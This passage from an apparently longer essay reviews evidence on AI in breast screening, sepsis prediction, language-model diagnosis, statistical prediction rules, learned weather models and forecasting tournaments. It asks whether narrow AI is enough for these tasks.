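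An image classifier takes a scan and returns a score. For example, the German product Vara MG reads mammograms, the X-rays taken in breast screening. According to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, its developers trained it on more than 2 million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and biopsies. It scores each new examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). To make the score usable, the developers set one threshold so that the software tags about 60% of examinations as normal, and another so that it raises an alert on the most suspicious 1.5%. A lower alert threshold would catch more cancers but also flag more healthy women.

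A general-purpose language model works mainly from text. It can read a case history, ask for more details, request tests and produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis. Its developers don't have to collect labelled scans for each disease, and the same model can assess both a rash and a heart murmur. But its answers are harder to score, because a list of ten possibilities may contain the right one alongside nine that would waste a doctor's time.

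### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a woman called back after screening wants to know.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 0.6% of them have breast cancer, and a hypothetical system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

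| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value = 54 / (54 + 497) ≈ 10%

About nine in ten alerts are false, although the system is right about 95% of the women. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by more than 160 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. In a clinic where 20% of patients had cancer, 82% of the system's alerts would be correct.

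A prevalence of 0.6% is realistic for screening, since the German programme diagnosed cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women in the study by Eisemann and colleagues. The example also shows why studies need to include healthy people. If everyone in a study is ill, researchers can't measure how often the system raises false alarms, and several of the best-known studies of language models have this problem.

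### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The main breast screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist's reading.

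*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), include a count of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. If AI had found only harmless tumours, it would have had little effect on this number.

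Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly met that standard. The result doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, so ecancer, a cancer news site, overstated it by reporting that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

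Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. MASAI is therefore good evidence that a screening programme can replace the second radiologist with software for most mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram in the AI group, so the trial did not test software alone against radiologists.

The German study, PRAIM, was larger but less rigorous. It covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and about 460,000 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist using Vara's software. Eisemann and colleagues report detecting 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, with slightly fewer women called back for further tests. Vara employed some of the researchers.

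The radiologists chose when to use the software, and this distorted the comparison. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The group without AI therefore received more of the suspicious cases. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical adjustment. The researchers tested the adjustment in several ways and it held up, but MASAI's random assignment avoids the problem. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

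In PRAIM, the software raised an alert when a radiologist was about to pass a suspicious examination as clear, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. This supports letting a narrow system handle the easier examinations alone, but the calculation still relies on radiologists for the other 43%, which include nearly all the cancers.

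*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), compares software with a doctor more directly. It tested the system against the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 past mammograms. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the radiologist, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. It therefore found more of the cancers but raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Both sensitivities look low next to the Swedish ones because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they counted many cancers that had barely begun to grow at the time of screening. The radiologist was at some disadvantage, since the NHS normally relies on two readers and a discussion when they disagree.

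### When the patients change

The best-known medical example of distribution shift is a model that used electronic health records to warn hospitals which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of these records, developed the model on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

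Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model got 0.63 in Michigan. At the usual alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

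Distribution shift probably explains part of the gap, because the Michigan patients came from another hospital and later years. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so some of the gap comes from disagreement about what the model should predict. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

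Modern image readers still have this problem. When researchers connected Google's mammography system to live NHS screening at 12 sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. They noticed the difference because they were checking, but a hospital that installed the software with the old threshold might have had too many false alarms, or missed cancers, without knowing why.

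Hospitals can deal with this shift by testing and monitoring locally, much as Waymo prepares for each new city, but they have to repeat the work for every site and every disease. This extra work counts against the argument that narrow AI is enough, and accuracy figures from one hospital leave it out.

### Language models on published cases

Since the 1950s, developers have tested diagnostic software on difficult teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, turns 304 of these cases into an interactive exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies each finding only on request. If the patient never had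 the test that is ordered, the model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result could give away the answer.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, instructs one language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the roles, it asked about hand sanitiser early and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

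MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 each, and 85.5% in a more expensive setting. The doctors got 19.9% right at $2,963 each. The gap is this wide partly because of the conditions in which the doctors worked. All 21 were generalists, while many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and other online sources, because the answers to the published cases are online. Doctors who can look things up and refer patients to colleagues do not get four in five diagnoses wrong. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

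Google's work on AMIE, its medical conversation system, gives an idea of how much the ban on searching matters. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 20 doctors read 302 difficult published cases. Their ten most likely diagnoses included the right one in 33.6% of cases without help and 44.4% with search engines and standard references. AMIE alone reached 59.1%. Search engines and references therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between unaided doctors and AMIE.

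Google then tested whether AMIE could gather the information itself. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had actors play patients in 159 scenarios, with one text conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor for each scenario. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The 20 doctors don't normally use text chat with patients, and in this format they couldn't hear, see or physically examine the person they were diagnosing. AMIE had trained on many simulated conversations in the same format.

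That handicap cannot explain the whole difference in diagnosis. When Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' conversations, it did about as well as it had with its own conversations, and better than the doctors. AMIE was therefore no better than the doctors at getting information from people, but it used the information better.

### Emergency records and real patients

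Published cases are tidy because someone has written them up. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) also used untidy cases, taken from the hospital records of 76 patients at an emergency department in Boston. They asked OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors marked the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

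| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's notes on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and the least information was available. There were only 76 patients, so this lead amounted to 9 more correct lists than the first doctor and 13 more than the second. By the time patients were admitted, the first doctor had almost caught up.

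The comparison was fair in that the model and the two doctors read the same text, but the doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they never met the patients. The doctors who did meet the patients weren't part of the comparison, but the text included their notes. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the records from arrival included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the later ones included the emergency doctor's findings and reasoning. The study shows that o1 is very good at giving a second opinion on the work of nurses and doctors, but not how it would do without that work.

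According to the earlier version, every patient had also been ill enough to be admitted. Most emergency departments send many people home, and a system that suspected something serious in all of them would raise many false alarms. The earlier version's title included the word "superhuman", but the version in *Science* does not.

In the same paper, o1-preview, an early release of o1, scored 89% on five cases about how to treat patients, against 34% for doctors using their normal reference tools. It did not beat doctors by a statistically significant margin at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the researchers had not examined which emergency patients the model got wrong. If its mistakes fell mostly on old people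 or those with unusual symptoms, a good average would hide that. OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times, and newer models would probably score higher on the same records, but that would not answer Xing's objection.

In 2026, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham reported much worse results after giving language models each case in stages, as a doctor would encounter it. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the information, but every model failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The two studies' results probably differ because they were scored differently. The Boston emergency study gave full marks to any list that contained the right diagnosis, even if the other entries were poor, whereas a doctor deciding which tests to order needs the whole list to be sensible.

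Google tested its diagnostic model, AMIE, with real patients between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but corrected any mistakes with the patient afterwards. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Specialists who did not know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the clinic doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

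This time the doctors had the advantages, because they saw or spoke to the patients and received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE may also have improved its own score by influencing the doctors, since they helped write the medical records that supplied the final diagnoses. Patients had to speak English as their main language and be able to use a computer, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so its effect on patients' health is unknown.

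The clinical evidence for general-purpose models is therefore much weaker than the evidence for AI mammogram readers. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. The AMIE study showed that a conversation with a supervised model was safe enough to justify a proper trial.

### Specialised against general models

Google changed AMIE between the two conversation studies in a way that bears on the case for narrow AI. For the study with actors, it had tuned the underlying model on medical questions and on real and simulated consultations. For the clinic study, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical tuning, only instructions that led the model through taking a history, testing possible diagnoses and explaining them to the patient. Google evidently thought a good general model with suitable instructions was fit for real patients. It did not compare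 the two versions on the same patients, however, so the change does not prove that tuning is useless.

Nori and colleagues ran the same cases on many general-purpose models, with and without MAI-DxO's five medical roles. The roles raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. They helped the weaker models most, so better general models needed less specialised help to diagnose correctly. With o3, the strongest model, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not statistically significant, although the roles still made its diagnoses much cheaper.

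Brodeur and colleagues also found that recent language models have done better on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s cases than older programs built specifically to generate lists of diagnoses, some of which took decades to develop. They took the older programs' scores from earlier papers that used different sets of cases, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Even a specialist program for this job has to cover most of medicine, which may be why general models do so well at it.

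General-purpose models have been weaker at reasoning about images and other non-text inputs, according to the *Science* paper, and neither MASAI nor PRAIM included one. But the narrow mammogram readers may also be near a limit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found areas under the curve of about 0.92 to 0.93 for several competing products on Norwegian data. A newer version of one product gave its highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found than the older version did, but to no more of the ones they had missed.

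The evidence from medicine only partly supports the argument for narrow AI. Narrow systems do very well when somebody has already decided what to look for and has a scan that might show it. The impressive results on open-ended diagnosis come from general-purpose models, so AMIE and MAI-DxO can support the claim that medicine doesn't require AGI, but not the claim that narrow AI is enough.

A hospital could assemble hundreds of classifiers instead, one for each disease, but somebody would still have to decide which to run on a tired 60-year-old with a sore back. Running them all would produce a false alarm for almost everyone. If each of 100 independent tests had a specificity of 95%, a healthy person would have less than a 1% chance of testing negative on all of them.

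### What diagnosis leaves out

Diagnosis is half of a doctor's job and deciding what to do is the other half, according to a doctor and medical educator in A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*. Two patients with the same cancer may need different treatment if one is frail, lives alone or cares more about the next year than the next ten. The Boston clinic's doctors produced practical, cheaper plans, which suggests that knowing local circumstances helps in choosing treatment. Google has since tested AMIE on managing illnesses over three visits, in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, but the patients were actors.

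In an emergency department, diagnosis may not be the most urgent part of the work. Brodeur and colleagues point out that staff there are often deciding who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whether to send someone home. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, noted that staff also examine patients and comfort families. Another commentator, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, mentioned teamwork and responsibility for what happens to the patient. Some of these tasks depend more on physical work or legal accountability than on intelligence, so AGI would not automatically take them over either. They limit what anyone can conclude from a diagnostic score, whether the system is narrow or general.

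Demand for radiologists has risen, even though reading images is a large part of their work and narrow AI is good at it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), an article in *Works in Progress*, that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

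This doesn't mean that the software has failed. Radiologists also plan scans, carry out biopsies and discuss results with other doctors, and faster reading leaves them more time for this work. Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, told reporters that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times, according to AJMC (2026). The number of scans is also growing. Eisemann and colleagues expect more work for German radiologists because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies, while programmes are already short of staff.

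Rules also keep up demand for radiologists. A binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram in Germany's screening programme, including the majority that software could apparently clear without them. The shortage of radiologists is therefore weak evidence about what narrow AI could do if health services let it work alone.

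## Forecasting: statistical rules, weather models and predictions of world events

Forecasting was the first of the three fields in which machines beat experts, and simple formulas did so long before anyone trained software to read mammograms. The field includes very different tasks. A lender predicts which firms will go bankrupt, a weather centre computes next Tuesday's winds, and a political forecaster estimates the chance that a government will fall by Christmas. Narrow systems have done very well at the first two, but the recent successes at the third come from general-purpose models.

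### Formulas against experts

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 that compared the judgement of trained people with a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well in all but one, and a critic later found a statistical error in that study, which should have counted as a tie. The people always had the information used in the formula, and sometimes more.

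The formulas were usually weighted sums. To predict how well applicants will do at graduate school, for example, a statistician puts their test scores and grades on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit data on past students. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that this fitting is often unnecessary, because equal weights work well if people choose sensible measurements and know whether a higher score on each one should raise or lower the prediction.

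The table shows three of his comparisons as correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
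| Professors' later ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights do worse in two of the rows because fitting to a small sample picks up chance patterns along with the real one. Dawes estimates that fitting needs 15 or 20 past cases for each measurement. The human figure in the last row is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

In another study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. A rule that used only the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% correctly.

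Later research has supported these results. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8.

These results support the modest form of the argument, that a task may not need general intelligence, because the formula only adds three numbers. They also show that a method can beat experts and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The formula's correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of the variation in the Oregon ratings, against 4% for the admissions committee. Dawes suspected that much of the rest was chance, which no forecaster could have predicted.

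Statistical rules also depended on experts to supply their information. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did.

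Meehl gave an example of what a formula can miss. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, even though it has no variable for broken legs. But Meehl knew that experts overrule good formulas too often because they see such exceptions where there are none.

This history is a good reason to distrust the step from "the machine predicts better" to "we don't need the other abilities". But experts may keep a task out of habit as well as necessity. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, though no clinician was known to do better. Machines can also do more than they could in 1979. A modern program for reading mammograms picks out features from the image itself, which Dawes reserved for experts.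 People still have to decide what is worth predicting, and an advocate of narrow AI can accept that if the claim is about narrow AI together with people.

### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Weather forecasting suits narrow AI better than almost any other work. The target is clear, forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, and good global records go back decades. Computers took over the main calculations long ago, so the recent competition has mostly been between two kinds of program.

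A physical model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until the forecast reaches a week ahead. It approximates clouds and other things smaller than a box. These calculations require a supercomputer.

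A learned model leaves out the equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and outputs the state six hours ahead:

state in 6 hours = f(state now, state 6 hours ago)

Here f is a neural network. The developers trained it on past weather by comparing its output with what happened next and adjusting the network to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the new starting point, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 six-hour steps. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting*, Remi Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures.

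Training of this kind blurs forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected error is an average of the two, which matches neither outcome. GenCast, a successor from 2024, avoids this by generating many separate, plausible forecasts. If the storm hits the city in 12 of 50 forecasts, the chance of a hit is about 24%. GenCast beat ECMWF's own set of physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

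Both systems have since been superseded by learned models that weather services use every day. ECMWF began running its model, AIFS, in February 2025 and added a version that produces multiple forecasts that July. It reported gains of up to 20% over its physical model on some measures. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a model built on GraphCast, which needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its physical counterpart. The service said that the first version was better at forecasting the paths of tropical storms but worse at forecasting their strength. Both organisations still run their physical models, and the American service also combines the two kinds of model in one set of forecasts.

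Hurricane forecasting allows a rare comparison between models and human experts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study many models and then issue an official track, which individual models seldom beat. A newer Google DeepMind model beat it in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. The model's average error five days ahead was about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physical model. This was one season with 13 named storms, so the exact margin could easily change. The centre's forecasters also used the Google model's output, so the official track was not independent of it.

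### Weather that has never happened before

Learned weather models are weakest on record-breaking extremes, where a forecast may matter most. In the 2025 paper *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast and other leading learned models on record heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physical model did better at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and the errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

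This is distribution shift again, because a network trained on past weather has no example of a temperature above the old record, whereas the equations for air and heat still apply at such temperatures. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this weakness by removing every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from the training data for FourCastNet, a model from the chip company Nvidia. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those elsewhere. So a learned model can apply a pattern in a new place, but it has trouble with events stronger than any in its training data.

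Learned models also get much of their data from physical models. GraphCast and GenCast were trained on about 40 years of weather from ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physical model, which filled in the temperature and wind where nobody had measured them. Each day's forecast also starts from an estimate of the present weather that depends on a physical model. A weather service that switched off its physical models would therefore lose a source of training data and starting estimates, as well as a backup.

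None of this is an argument for AGI. Physical weather models are also narrow, and combining the two kinds of model addresses some of each one's weaknesses. More intelligence would not remove the limit set by chaos. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Of all kinds of forecasting, weather best supports the argument for narrow AI.

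### Scoring a forecast of world events

Forecasters of elections, wars and company results have far less data. Each election is different, and much of the evidence is in news reports. Researchers call the best human forecasters superforecasters, based on their accuracy in earlier tournaments. To compare them with machines, researchers need a way to score probability forecasts.

The usual one is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, take the forecast probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score for a set of questions is the average:

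Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a bill will pass, 70% that a minister will resign and 20% that two countries will sign a treaty. The bill passes, the minister stays, and the countries don't sign.

| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.18 |

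Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Most of the error here comes from the forecast about the minister, because squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily.

Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If you believe the chance is q but announce p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q. Announcing a higher or lower probability than you believe therefore makes your expected score worse.

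### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on questions about events that have not happened yet. In tests on past events, a model may have read the answer during training or may find it by searching, and using future events avoids this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* warned that earlier claims of parity had not ruled out such leaks.

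In 2025, large language models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters. The best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 68% would score about 0.10, and one who always gave it 72% would score about 0.08. The institute projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

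They seem to have done so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI led the group, which also included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

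The benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about series such as share prices and economic statistics, where a program can quickly look up how often similar changes have happened. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and more of them concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system had narrowly overtaken them.

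Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to doubt the result, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024. To compare them with systems answering newer questions, the institute has to extrapolate statistically, which it admits grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. A new round with human forecasters, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, would address the first problem, but it would address the second only if the institute let them work as they usually do.

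The copying objection concerns market questions, where a system can see the current market price, which already reflects the judgement of many people. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it was adding almost nothing. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants as of August and found that none clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This suggests that the best AI may owe part of its score on these questions to human traders, but the superforecasters did not clearly improve on the traders either.

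### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests machines against people forecasting at the same time. In the first third of 2026, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 questions that automated forecasters ("bots") also answered. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' answers. This setup avoids the two main complaints about ForecastBench's human baseline, which are that it is old and that its forecasters worked alone.

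Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so none could make the team through luck on the 99 questions used in the comparison. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table uses figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

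| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the Pros gave a 60% probability to something that then happened, a score of −20 would correspond to a bot forecast of 49%, and −1.25 to one of 59%. The bots nearly closed the gap in less than a year, after four seasons with no clear progress, so Good Judgment's remark that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin is out of date.

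The Pros may still have been slightly ahead. Metaculus reports that they did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots, but teams of 30 or more did worse than teams of ten because the extra bots were weaker.

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The contest also rewards those who stay closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can check the news at any hour. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*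 (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, had already compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Taken together, the results put the best machines about level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but they don't show a clear lead over superforecasters working in teams. It is clearer that machines are improving than exactly how they now compare with people.

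### What kind of system makes these predictions

The bots in these contests run on general-purpose language models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another checks their reasoning and produces the final number. The ten highest-placed independent bot-makers on Metaculus who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

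Metaculus's own bots show that forecasting may need little specialised software. They search for news and give a language model about 30 lines of instructions, which include considering how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could turn out either way. Each bot then makes five forecasts and combines them. The bot using GPT-5.1 placed 18th of 173. Bots this simple had reached the top ten in most of the earlier tournaments, so the extra software others build seems to be starting to matter more.

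These systems answer questions about petrol prices, court cases and the Pope's travels, so they need to understand a great many subjects. They get that understanding from models built for general use. Someone defending narrow AI could still reasonably call the finished products narrow because they only forecast, and a few companies also train models of their own. Torchcast, which had the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, combines its own models with commercial language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) suggested that specialised software put a forecaster about nine months ahead of the underlying model alone. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also from Astral Codex Ten, later put the lead at about six months.

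Forecasting world events therefore poses the same problem for the argument as open-ended medical diagnosis, because the systems that do well are neither AGI nor narrow. If developers had built only narrow systems, the organizers of these tournaments would have had few AI systems to enter.

### Why a forecast is not a decision

Even a perfect forecaster couldn't decide what to do from the forecast alone, because the decision also depends on the value of what could be lost and what it takes to protect it. Suppose a warehouse owner can move the stock upstairs for £10,000, and a flood would otherwise destroy £200,000 of it. Moving it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a flood is above 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. The weather service supplies the probability, and the owner supplies the other two numbers. If the forecast is 4%, the owner should leave the stock where it is, but a museum should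 probably move irreplaceable paintings. When lives or liberties could be lost, people disagree about how to value them, and better forecasting doesn't settle the disagreement.

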